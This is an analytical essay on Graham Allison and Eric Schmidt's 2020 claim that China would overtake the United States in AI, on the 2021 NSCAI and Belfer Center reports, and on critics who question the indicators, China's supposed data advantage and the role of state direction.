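# Graham Allison, Eric Schmidt and the US security establishment on China's advantages in AI

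## The 2020 paper: why Allison and Schmidt expected China to overtake

Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard and a former director of its Belfer Center, a research institute for international affairs. Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google and has advised the Pentagon on technology. In 2020 and 2021 they warned Washington that China had become an equal in artificial intelligence (AI) and could soon overtake the United States. The warnings appeared in three documents: a paper they wrote together, a Harvard report that Allison led, and the final report of a national commission that Schmidt chaired. In all three, the case for China rests on a huge population, abundant data and a government that can mobilize the country. The warnings were conditional and came with lists of American advantages.

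Allison and Schmidt wrote the paper for the US security establishment, meaning the officials, former officials, advisers and commissions that shape national security policy. Its members disagreed about China, and Allison and Schmidt complained that many of them insisted China could never be more than a "near-peer competitor" in AI.

AI in the 2020 paper mostly means machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples (its training data) instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most of the progress that impressed Allison and Schmidt came from deep learning, a recent breakthrough that does this with large artificial neural networks. Their examples are face recognition, speech recognition, payments and drones. Language models play no part in the argument, as ChatGPT only came out two years later.

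### The plan, the speech and the book

China's cabinet, the State Council, released a national AI plan in July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its targets in three steps. By 2020, Chinese AI was to match the most advanced levels abroad, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, "some technologies and applications" were to lead the world, with a core industry above 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to be the world's primary center of AI innovation, with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan. The drafters acknowledged weaknesses, including a lack of original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and a shortage of top talent. They also counted massive data and huge demand for applications among China's unique advantages, three years before Allison and Schmidt did.

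That November, Schmidt described the plan at a Washington conference held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank. He said China would draw level with the United States by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He was summarizing the plan, but he overstated it, since its targets for 2025 cover only some technologies and do not mention the United States. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) then presented the summary as his own forecast. His own forecast was milder. According to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he expected the American lead to last for the next five years, after which the two countries would possibly be "kind of" level. CNAS's commentary *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible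 Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) called the speech a wake-up call and reported that some in the military and Silicon Valley had scoffed at the plan when it came out.

The third ingredient was *AI Superpowers* (2018), a book by Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who once ran Google's business in China. According to a review in Fortune (2018), Lee argued that AI had passed from an age of discovery, which favors brilliant researchers, into an age of implementation, which favors competent engineers with a lot of data. Implementation means putting known methods to use at scale rather than inventing new ones.

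Lee defended the thesis at an event that the think tank published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. AI had seen one real breakthrough in sixty-two years, deep learning, so he would not count on another within ten. Until one came, the best way to improve a product was to get more data. He reckoned that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and learned three to four times as much about each, because Chinese people did everything on their phones. Multiplied together, that makes roughly a tenfold advantage. Lee conceded that the premise might be wrong, and that a new breakthrough would probably favor the United States. (He also had a stake in the answer, since his venture fund invested almost exclusively in China.)

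Allison and Schmidt took a good deal from Lee. They credit his book for their account of how China's AI campaign began and refer readers to it for more on the role of data. Lee also guided Allison around Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district.

### Three versions of one argument

The text first appeared in The National Interest as *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* References within the essay date it to late 2019. Allison wrote that he had worked with "a prominent leader in the technology industry", who, according to a closing note, had requested anonymity. The essay nonetheless quotes Schmidt by name as an authority on what data collection might have done for the Soviet Union.

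The 2020 paper itself, the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, came out in August with Schmidt's name added. It has 58 footnotes and some updated dates, but its argument and the wording of its central forecast are the same as in the earlier version.

Project Syndicate published a short newspaper commentary by Allison and Schmidt, *Is China Winning the AI Race?*, in the same month as the paper. The two are easy to confuse because the Belfer Center's page labels the paper as a Project Syndicate piece. The commentary, which The ASEAN Post republished in full, opens with the pandemic. China locked down the 60 million people of Hubei province, used algorithms to track their movements, and issued phone apps with health codes that determined who had to quarantine. Allison and Schmidt treat this as an early test of each country's ability to mobilize AI against a national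 security threat, and conclude that Beijing succeeded, thanks to its large datasets, while Washington failed. They do not separate the effect of the algorithms from that of the lockdown, so this is weak evidence about AI. The commentary also makes a bolder claim than the paper, that China is "already surpassing" American capabilities where it matters most, and it omits the paper's five-year forecast and its distinction between implementation and breakthroughs.

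### Six groups of indicators

Allison and Schmidt's main judgment in the Belfer Center paper is that China "stands today as a full-spectrum peer competitor", meaning that it equals the United States in both commercial and military uses of AI. They support this with indicators under six headings. The table gives one comparison from each.

| Heading | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 900 million users of WeChat Pay | 22 million users of Apple Pay |
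| Financial markets | 5 of every 10 venture capital dollars invested in AI in 2018 | 4 of every 10 |
| Papers and patents | 2.5 AI patents filed in 2018 for each American one | 1 |
| International competitions | 84 gold medals at the school informatics olympiad | 52 |
| Talent | 185,000 computer science graduates a year | 65,000 |
| Operating environment | 38% willing to share personal data for a reward, 8% unwilling | 25% willing, 23% unwilling |

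Allison and Schmidt give the most space to products. Besides payments, they cite face recognition, where Chinese teams took the top five places in a US government agency's 2018 test, and speech, where China's iFlytek had 700 million users against 375 million for Apple's Siri. The drone maker DJI held 70 percent of the world market. Several of these figures reflect the size of the Chinese market at least as much as the quality of Chinese AI.

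Allison and Schmidt cite a projection by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American research organization, that China would lead in the most-cited 50% of AI papers in 2019, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025. They also caution that China was still behind in breakthrough papers and that not all patents are equal.

Allison and Schmidt note that China had 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States 116. But computing power, or compute, is a minor part of the paper. In AI, they write, "brain power matters more than computing power."

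### Scale, data and mobilization

Such indicators show where a country stands now. To argue that China would keep gaining, Allison and Schmidt also give three causes that reinforce one another.

Allison and Schmidt begin with China's population of 1.4 billion, which gives it the largest domestic market in the world, so a Chinese company can grow very large before it sells anything abroad. The large population also helps China produce 1.3 million graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, compared with 300,000 in the United States. It also generates more data, because more people are using more services.

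The argument depends mostly on those records because, as Schmidt had explained in his CNAS talk, the algorithms of the day needed millions or billions of examples. He said AI could therefore learn about traffic, which happens every day, far more easily than about terrorism, which is rare. According to the 2020 paper, people in China who pay for coffee, repay loans and give to charity through one app produce a detailed record of their behavior, from which a system can learn to predict who will repay a loan or what a customer will buy. Cameras in streets and buildings add images. China also has plenty of cheap labor to clean up the messy raw records, and privacy rules and public attitudes put few obstacles in the way.

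The state also supplies companies with data. According to Allison and Schmidt, the Communist Party gave China's top four face recognition firms access to a database of more than 1.4 billion citizen photos. They cite an unnamed venture capitalist's estimate that such firms had a million times more images than their American counterparts. They therefore compare China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil, as Lee had done before them.

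The remaining cause is state mobilization, in which a government uses targets, money, protected markets and access to official data to speed up a technology. Allison and Schmidt take their account of it from Kai-Fu Lee. It starts in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Many in China had thought this impossible, and the defeat became a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that prompted the United States to start its space program. President Xi Jinping declared that China had to lead in AI and set the targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. He designated five companies as national champions: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. Allison and Schmidt report that within twelve months, investment in Chinese AI startups had overtaken investment in American ones.

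Allison and Schmidt say a champion gets subsidies, protection from foreign competition at home, and government data. In a footnote they cite Gregory Allen, an analyst at CNAS, who adds that the title brought a privileged role in setting technical standards and was meant to give the companies confidence. China has fifteen cities of more than 10 million people and a hundred of more than 1 million, and performance targets led them to compete to install road sensors for driverless cars and cameras for a surveillance program known as "sharp eyes".

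Allison and Schmidt say that this differs from central planning, because Xi recognized that companies would have to lead. The 2017 plan lists "market-dominant" among its basic principles, meaning that companies choose the technology while the government guides, funds and regulates. Much of the money came from local governments. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), the CNAS report that Allison and Schmidt cite, Allen found that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion.

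### Why the Party would not let up

Allison and Schmidt thought China's government would stay interested in AI because it was a means for the Party to stay in power as well as a source of growth. Ruling 1.4 billion people from the center is very hard, and Americans had assumed since the fall of the Soviet Union that authoritarian governments would eventually fail at it, but AI might prove that assumption wrong.

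In the Belfer Center paper, Allison and Schmidt describe a feedback loop. The Party's authority lets it collect data without the limits that Western constitutions impose. It uses AI to learn from the data what people do and want, and this knowledge strengthens its authority, which lets it collect more data. Allison and Schmidt apply the economics of large internet platforms to the Party. A network gains value with every user, and a company at the center of one network has a head start in the next, as WeChat had when it moved from messages to payments. On this view, the Party could hold the same central position in a whole society.

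Allison and Schmidt compare the Chinese Communist Party to Amazon at length. Xi has ninety million Party members to recruit, keep loyal and police, while Amazon has more than a hundred million Prime subscribers. Amazon's algorithms suggest what members might like, reveal their habits and catch those who break the rules. Allison and Schmidt ask which of these tools Xi would not be using. They call the union of AI and one-party rule "a marriage made in hell", and they think the United States was right not to compete in this part of the race. They use the comparison to explain why mobilization would last, but they argue by analogy and give little evidence of how well the Party's systems worked.

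### What the United States had, and the condition

Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to keep its lead for a decade in advanced semiconductors, quantum computing and business software. American companies owned the platforms that most of the world used, such as Android and Facebook, and English was the common language of science and the web. About half of the world's leading AI researchers worked for American companies.

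Allison and Schmidt consider recruitment the most valuable American advantage. They argue that the most capable one in a million people push a technology forward. If the United States can recruit from all 7.7 billion people on Earth, it has a pool of about 7,700 such people. China, which naturalized only about a thousand foreigners in the year they cite, draws on its own population of 1.4 billion, which includes about 1,400. But they also list American handicaps: restrictive immigration policy, technology companies wary of working with the Pentagon, laws that make large datasets hard to assemble, and the threat of antitrust action against the biggest firms.

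Allison and Schmidt write that China has the advantage if the decade's progress comes mainly from implementation, because the quantity of good data would then decide the outcome. They give the advantage to the United States if progress comes from breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, where top researchers would be decisive.

Allison and Schmidt do not argue for either possibility in detail, although their forecast needs the first. The case for it comes from Lee, and it was contested at the time. A study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Allen quotes in the CNAS report, counted 977 top AI researchers in China and 5,518 in the United States. Lee did not think this gap was a great barrier. Some researchers at leading Western institutions agreed, arguing that other laboratories quickly replicate any breakthrough. (If they are right, the condition is less even than it looks, because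 China would soon share in American breakthroughs too.) But many of the people Allen spoke to expected the shortage of top talent to hold China back.

### The forecast and the advice

Allison and Schmidt's "best judgment" was that, on the current trajectory, the United States would keep "a narrow lead" for the next five years, after which China would "catch up and pass us quickly".

The five years end in August 2025 if counted from August 2020, or in late 2024 if counted from the National Interest essay, where the same sentence had already appeared. In 2017 Schmidt had forecast possible parity in 2022, so the date had moved two or three years later but was still five years away. Allison and Schmidt do not say what would count as passing the United States. Elsewhere they write of China overtaking it "in applying AI", which is probably the fairest reading, since they expected American chips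 to stay ahead for the whole decade.

Allison and Schmidt wrote "on the current trajectory" because they wanted to change it. The paper closes with five pointers for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had recently set up with Schmidt as chair. They wrote that Americans should recognize that they face a serious competitor, aim to be the smartest since they cannot be the biggest, recruit from the whole world, and build on both the reach of English and the head start of American platforms. The last two pointers describe assets the country already had more than steps it should take, and the paper contains no budget. Schmidt was more concrete at a think tank event later that August, where he said the United States would lose the lead without billions of dollars more for research, as Vanian (2020) reported for Fortune in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt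 warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*.

The fifth pointer is cooperation, because Allison and Schmidt worried about where an AI arms race would end. The nuclear race reached a plateau once each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, and the stalemate made both cautious. Allison and Schmidt looked for an equivalent in AI but found none. They therefore asked whether Washington should repeat what it tried in 1945, when President Truman had his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, consider sharing the atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union. That effort failed, and they acknowledged that a joint approach to military AI might fail too, but they thought the risks justified exploring it. They also recalled the hotline and the arms control treaties that the superpowers agreed on after coming close to war. As a model for combining rivalry with cooperation, they cited Apple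 and Samsung, which competed in the smartphone market while Samsung was the largest supplier of parts for Apple's phones.

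## The 2021 reports from Harvard and the National Security Commission

### The Commission's finding

The 2020 paper ended with advice for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which published its conclusions seven months later. Congress had set up the Commission in 2018 through the annual defense policy act. According to NSCAI's *Preface*, the Commission's task was to recommend how to "advance the development" of AI to meet the country's security and defense needs. Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners, including AI researchers, business executives and national security specialists. Schmidt's vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. The commissioners approved a final report of more than 760 pages on March 1, 2021.

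In the best-known sentence of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners warned that China, with its "might, talent, and ambition", could take first place in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". In the report's chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, they wrote that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, although the gap was closing quickly. They gave China "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading center of AI innovation in the coming decade.

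In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work call China an AI peer "in many areas" and a leader "in some applications". This is a weaker claim than "full-spectrum peer competitor", the phrase Schmidt had put his name to the previous August. At the meeting where the commission approved the report, he said his concern was "that we are ahead but that they are catching up", according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*.

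### The AI stack

The commissioners thought of AI as a bundle of technologies, which they arranged in a stack of six layers. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* defines each layer. At a Pentagon briefing on April 9, 2021, Work compared the two countries layer by layer. The table follows Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

| Layer | What it covers | Ahead, according to Work | His reason or reservation |
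|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | The people who create and manage all the other layers | United States | It attracts the best people in the world, but could lose them through bad immigration policy |
| Data | The material from which systems learn | China | It has a lot of data and fewer privacy restrictions |
| Hardware | Chips, cloud computing, storage and networks | United States | The West as a whole is stronger, but depends on factories in Taiwan |
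| Algorithms | The mathematical operations that turn data into answers | United States | China is pushing hard and could catch up in five to ten years |
| Applications | Products that make the answers useful for a task | China | It is a little ahead in putting applications to use at scale |
| Integration | Fitting all the layers together into a working system | China | It has a coherent national strategy for combining them |

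The United States and China each led in three of the six layers, and Work called it "a really, really tight competition". He still put the United States ahead overall, because he considered talent, hardware and algorithms the most important layers. Breaking Defense's *China Leads US In 3 Of 6 AI Areas* explained that America's strengths lie in the fundamental layers and China's in the more visible upper ones, although it also counts data, where China leads, as the second most fundamental layer. Work also argued that China's government evidently did not believe it was leading yet, since its stated goal was to lead the world by 2030.

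The verdict on integration is probably the least well supported. The Commission defines integration as the engineering problem of connecting AI to existing data flows and old equipment. Work put China ahead because its government had a strategy, but that does not show that Chinese systems worked better once installed.

The American lead in hardware was fragile for another reason. Work said that if China seized Taiwan, the United States could go from two generations ahead to two generations behind. (A generation is a step in manufacturing technology that fits more circuitry onto a chip.)

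Work gave no measurements for any of the layers. When a reporter asked about Schmidt's estimate that China was perhaps two years behind, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said such a lead was very difficult to measure, and Work agreed. The scorecard is therefore expert opinion, but it shows where Work disagreed with the 2020 paper. Allison and Schmidt had centered their case on data and treated computing power as secondary. Work accepted that China had the advantage in data but thought hardware mattered more to the overall result.

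### What the commissioners wanted done

The commissioners proposed a White House Technology Competitiveness Council, led by the vice president, to write a national technology strategy and reconcile security, economic and scientific priorities.

They also wanted federal funding for AI research outside defense to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. Work said the Pentagon should spend about $8 billion a year on AI research. These two amounts add up to the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment", and they expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years.

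Schmidt and Work put the cost of reviving American chip manufacturing at perhaps $35 billion. The United States no longer made the most advanced chips, and a single plant 110 miles from China produced the vast majority of them. The commissioners wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China. To slow China down, they proposed that the United States and its allies coordinate export controls (legal limits on selling listed goods abroad) on the machines that make advanced chips.

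On talent, they proposed new visa and green card rules for highly skilled immigrants, measures to make it easier for these immigrants to change jobs, and an academy to train technologists for government service. On data, the executive summary proposed large open datasets for researchers but did not propose trying to match the scale of China's data collection.

The commissioners wrote that they were not calling for the US to copy China by adopting a state-directed economy, a five-year plan or "military-civil fusion", China's policy of moving civilian technology into its armed forces. But such policies are not very clearly distinct from a government-led strategy, and Schmidt and Work defended industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries.

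They also opposed cutting all ties between American and Chinese companies and researchers, who depended on one another, because doing so could harm Americans. NSCAI recommended "targeted disentanglement" in sensitive sectors and a regular dialogue between the two governments on science and technology.

### The Harvard report

In December 2021, the Belfer Center published *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021), a wider comparison covering AI, 5G mobile networks, quantum technology, semiconductors, biotechnology and green energy. Allison and his colleagues repeat the 2020 verdict that China is a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI and add that it is already the "undisputed No. 1" in many AI races.

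Much of their AI chapter updates the 2020 paper. China's gold medals at the school informatics olympiad had risen to 88 and America's to 55. Apple Pay's American users had doubled to 44 million, still far below WeChat Pay's total. The chapter also includes newer evidence that China had overtaken the United States in total citations of AI papers in 2020 and had six times as many patent publications in deep learning. But seven of the ten most valuable AI startups were American and three were Chinese, which is hard to reconcile with a verdict of parity in every area.

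Some of the numbers were old. The count of iFlytek's users comes from a January 2019 company announcement. Allison and colleagues also repeat the comparison of venture capital for 2018, but the article they cite was published in February 2018 and covers funding in the previous year.

Allison and colleagues put several caveats only in footnotes. They write in the main text that the United States has conceded face recognition because of privacy concerns, but add in a footnote that the country is a strong contender in computer vision, the larger field that includes face recognition. In another footnote, they write that American researchers win far more best-paper awards at the major AI conferences, which they take as a sign of breakthroughs.

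In 2021, Allison and colleagues kept the 2020 paper's condition about implementation and breakthroughs but changed the description of a breakthrough. The version in The National Interest gives deep learning as its example, whereas in 2021 they wrote of leaps "in algorithms and hardware". The mention of hardware took account of an American strength that the earlier paper had played down. They also dropped the five-year forecast from the AI chapter and quoted the Commission's warning about the next decade instead.

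The reports make more cautious claims about China's position in chips. American companies held 48% of the world market and Chinese companies 5%. American companies also sold 55% of the world's chipmaking equipment and 85% of its chip design software. But the American share of chip manufacturing had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 12%, while the Chinese share had risen from less than 1% to 15%.

Morris Chang, who founded the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, estimated that China was one to two years behind in design and five years behind his company in manufacturing. Allison and colleagues concluded that China would more likely than not become a "top-tier player" by 2030. They qualified this in a footnote. In their most likely scenario, China would be the largest producer, but of older types of chip, while TSMC would still lead in the most advanced ones. They also warned that cutting China off completely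 from advanced chips would be "self-sabotaging", since China accounted for 36% of American chip sales. The Commission's proposal was narrower because it concerned the machines used to make chips.

Research spending reflects the division between implementation and breakthroughs. Adjusted for price differences, China's total grew from 12% of the American total in 2000 to 90% in 2020, and Allison and colleagues expected China to pass the United States within a decade. But the United States accounted for 60% of the world's spending on basic research and China for 20%. China spent almost $70 billion a year more than the United States on experimental development, which turns research results into products.

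On talent, they repeat the 2020 paper's graduate numbers and add that four of every five Chinese students abroad now returned home. But according to a footnote in the AI chapter, more than 90% of Chinese students who earn AI doctorates in the United States stay for at least five years. Both figures can be true because the return rate covers Chinese students in every subject and country. The figure for AI doctorates matters more here, and it favors the United States.

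Allison and colleagues also address the objection that many Americans expected Japan to overtake them in the 1980s and it never did. They reply that China is a much larger rival. Neither Japan's economy nor its research spending ever reached half the American level, while China's economy was already 15% larger than America's after adjusting for prices. Japanese companies had also developed products for their home market that sold poorly abroad, whereas China was building 5G networks around the world. These differences in size and exports are reasons the comparison with Japan may fail, but they are little evidence of who would invent the next generation of AI.

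### How far the documents depend on one another

Allison and colleagues attribute the phrase "full-spectrum peer competitor" to Schmidt, whom they describe as one of America's most respected technology leaders. Their footnote cites the 2020 paper, which Allison wrote with Schmidt, and a later commentary by Schmidt, so Allison is partly quoting himself. Schmidt was also one of the report's six outside reviewers, none of whom is responsible for the final product, according to the acknowledgments.

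Allison and colleagues list six key sources for the AI chapter. One is the Commission, and three others have ties to it: Schmidt, the commissioner Jason Matheny, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose founding director was Matheny. The other two are Kai-Fu Lee, who had supplied much of the argument in 2020, and Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics.

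Because these three documents have so much in common, they are much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. The Commission's report probably deserves the most weight, since Schmidt needed the agreement of 14 other people, and it concludes that the United States is currently ahead. Allison and colleagues omit that conclusion from their AI chapter, though they quote the report's warning about the next decade.

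Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, resigned in 2021 over the slow pace of technological change in the military. That October he told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the outcome was already "a done deal", according to DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021). Synced's *China Has Won AI Battle With U.S., Says Ex-Pentagon Software Chief* (2021) gives his reasons: Chinese companies had to work with their government and were investing massively without regard to ethics.

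Chaillan and Work agreed that the Pentagon was moving too slowly. Work had said so in April, and Chaillan had seen it from the inside. But a slow Pentagon is poor evidence that China had won in AI as a whole, because most American AI came from private companies. Unlike Chaillan's reported remarks, Work's approach of assessing the layers one at a time allows for this. Chaillan also had a commercial interest, since the technology site Verdict noted that he had founded a cybersecurity startup whose customers included federal agencies. Verdict also quoted an analyst who thought he was right.

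### Commercial interests, secrecy and the Cold War

The Commission faced a similar suspicion. Its members included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andrew Jassy of Amazon Web Services; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud. Defense One asked whose values the report represented when four of the 15 commissioners came from these companies. All four companies sell cloud computing, and the commissioners recommended a national research infrastructure that would include cloud resources. Work also wanted the Pentagon to prioritize commercial AI products.

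Horvitz replied that the Commission had consulted academics and civil society organizations. He had also abstained from work on the recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector, to avoid a conflict of interest. Steve Chien, a commissioner from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said the country needed universities, small businesses and large technology companies. These are reasonable answers, but one commissioner's abstention from one set of recommendations does not resolve the conflict of interest for the other three companies. That conflict is a reason to check the assessment of China against the views of people who had nothing to gain from the spending, though it does not make the assessment wrong.

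Such checking was difficult at first, because the Commission met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit group, sued in 2019 for access to the Commission's meetings and records, and complained that the Commission had operated "almost entirely in secret". The government argued that a body subject to freedom of information law could not also be subject to the law requiring advisory committees to hold open meetings. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020) that both laws applied. A month later the Commission announced its first public plenary meeting, as EPIC (2020) reported.

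In their preface, the commissioners call transparency one of their two guiding principles. They cite five public plenary sessions, more than 2,500 pages of released material and more than 700 pages of drafts that they posted for comment. The preface does not mention that EPIC had to go to court. The parties settled the case in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

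Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies, objected to the commission's whole outlook in an article for The Nation, *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*. He thought the commissioners had revived the Cold War claim of a weapons "gap", this time about China and AI instead of the Soviet Union and missiles. He predicted that their program would turn leading universities into outposts of the Pentagon, lead to discrimination against Chinese scholars and take money from medicine and climate policy. He argued that the United States would have to become more like China to beat it. He acknowledged that the commissioners opposed cutting all scientific links, wanted standards against biased algorithms and cautioned against giving machines too much power over life and death.

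His point about Cold War thinking is well founded. The commissioners proposed a second National Defense Education Act (Congress passed the first in response to Sputnik), and Schmidt and Work compared their technology council to the National Security Council of the late 1940s. The charge that they would militarize research is weaker, because four fifths of the $40 billion they wanted for AI research was for non-defense work. The commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest. But they wanted Washington to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

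## The replies on indicators, data and state direction

Klare objected mainly to the Commission's recommendations. Other critics doubted the premise that China had caught up in AI and would soon lead. They questioned the indicators, China's supposed advantage in data, and the idea that a government can direct a country into the lead. The most damaging reply came from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who argued that China is weak at implementation, the area where Allison and Schmidt expected it to win.

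### Counts that grow with population

A country with four times as many people will usually have more app users, graduates and patents, whether or not its AI is any better. Ding told Vanian (2019), for *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that researchers outside China cited American AI patents and papers more often than Chinese ones, which suggests the Chinese ones were of lower quality. Official incentives may be part of the reason. According to CEPA's *The Funhouse Mirror of Chinese Statistics*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, China rewards people for the number of patents they submit, not for what the patents earn. Allison and Schmidt had warned that raw patent numbers need "a grain of salt", but in the Belfer Center paper they still listed them as evidence that China was "laying the intellectual groundwork for a generational advantage".

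Ding cited the same paper when he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that some studies inflate China's capacity because of its number of computer science graduates. In his written testimony (Ding, 2023, in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*), he instead counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. For 2020 and 2021 he found 29 in China and 159 in the United States. (In an interview that June he had recalled the numbers as about 100 and 400, so the ratio is more reliable than the counts.) This is a low bar, and it measures where students could learn from an active researcher, not how many did. But it does show that a total of 185,000 graduates is a poor measure of their training.

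Some of the indicators were tests of performance, which is the best answer to these criticisms. Chinese teams took the top five places in the American government's face recognition test and three of the top five in Stanford University's reading comprehension challenge. Allison and Schmidt also wrote that Baidu reached human-level speech recognition a year before Microsoft. The size of China's population does not explain results like these. They are the strongest part of the 2020 evidence, though they cover a few narrow tasks.

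### The venture capital figure

One indicator was out of date. Both Harvard documents state that Chinese startups received half of all AI venture capital in 2018 and American startups 40%. But their source, MIT Technology Review's *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year*, covers 2017, when China received 48% and the United States 38% of the $15.2 billion invested in AI startups. China led for the first time that year, but the United States still had more AI startups.

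China's lead in AI investment lasted a year. ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019) put the American share of AI venture capital in 2018 at 52.3%. *Tracking AI Investment* (2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a larger dataset and found that investment in Chinese AI companies roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017 and then fell most of the way back. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, a commentary on the same data, gives 2019 totals of $25.2 billion for American companies and $5.4 billion for Chinese ones.

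These numbers are not quite comparable with the ones Allison and Schmidt used. CSET counted private equity and acquisitions as well as venture capital, and including acquisitions lowers China's share considerably. It also relied on deals with disclosed values. But ABI Research counted venture capital alone and found the same reversal. The date matters because Allison and Schmidt were arguing from a trend, and they mistook the peak of a boom for part of a continuing rise. CSET's data came out the year before Allison and colleagues repeated the figure.

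*The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (Imbrie, Kania and Laskai, January 2020), a brief for CSET itself, made the same mistake, stating that Chinese AI startups attracted as much funding as American ones or more. China was close in one field, security and biometrics, which includes facial recognition. From 2015 to 2019, Chinese companies in that field raised $5.6 billion in disclosed investment, against $6.1 billion for American ones.

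### What data is good for

Kai-Fu Lee had calculated a tenfold Chinese advantage in data by multiplying the number of users by how much companies learn about each. Matt Sheehan, an analyst at the think tank MacroPolo, thought this left out most of what makes data useful. His *Much Ado About Data* (2019) makes the comparison on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Who is ahead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Neither, clearly | Chinese companies grow faster at home, but American ones reach the world: Facebook had 2.3 billion users and WeChat 1.1 billion |
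| Depth | China | People do more of their daily business through their phones |
| Quality | United States | Records are more accurate, and more of them are in consistent digital form |
| Diversity | United States | Its companies have users of many languages and ethnicities |
| Access | China | Police and city governments share camera footage with companies |

Sheehan called the comparison relatively subjective, and he qualified some of the verdicts. Many Chinese surveillance cameras had no AI, for instance, and many of those that did could not feed their footage into larger systems. On diversity, he thought China's deep records of both rich and poor consumers might help its companies in other emerging markets.

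The more basic objection is that data for one task seldom helps with another. Loan repayment records, for example, can improve credit scoring but not self-driving cars. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, Oxford scholars who replied to Allison in 2020, argued that surveillance data gives China no advantage in self-driving cars or drug discovery. CSET's *Messier than Oil* extends the point to weapons. Its researchers concluded that nobody can compare two countries' data without specifying the application, and that whoever first has clean, labeled data for that application is ahead. They thought China's commercial data was unlikely to help its armed forces, because military systems need data from the environments where they will operate. If they are right, this weakens the 2020 paper's claim of parity in national security, since most of the data Allison and Schmidt described was commercial.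 Imbrie and colleagues add that American forces collect more data in more places than their rivals, but store much of it in unusable forms.

Extra data also helps less and less within a single task. Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Loss, their measure of error, falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. When data is the limiting factor, loss is proportional to the amount of text raised to the power −0.095. Four times the text, roughly the ratio of China's population to America's, would therefore reduce loss by about 12% (4^−0.095 ≈ 0.88). Lee's tenfold advantage would reduce it by about 20%.

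This is only an illustration, because a small drop in loss can accompany a noticeable gain in ability, and Kaplan and colleagues derived the exponent from text, so it isn't evidence about facial recognition. A larger population also does not guarantee more usable text. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that China's 1.1 billion internet users may give it less of an advantage because a large share of internet data is in English.

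### The best evidence for a data advantage

Allison and Schmidt supported their claim about government data with an unnamed investor's estimate. The economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) provide much better evidence in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. They gathered information on China's facial recognition companies and their contracts with public security agencies. A company that works for such an agency often gains access to the agency's video. The economists used each agency's capacity to collect video to estimate how much came with a contract, which let them compare contracts that offered a lot of data with those that offered little.

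Both kinds of contract bring a company money and an official customer, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the data. Companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software. Beraja and colleagues argue that this is partly because a company can reuse the data, or an algorithm it has trained on the data, in products for private customers.

In a related study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same economists and Andrew Kao found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial recognition, that the purchases helped suppress later unrest, and that the companies involved innovated more as a result. This is close to the feedback loop between AI and Party authority that Allison and Schmidt had described mostly by analogy with Amazon.

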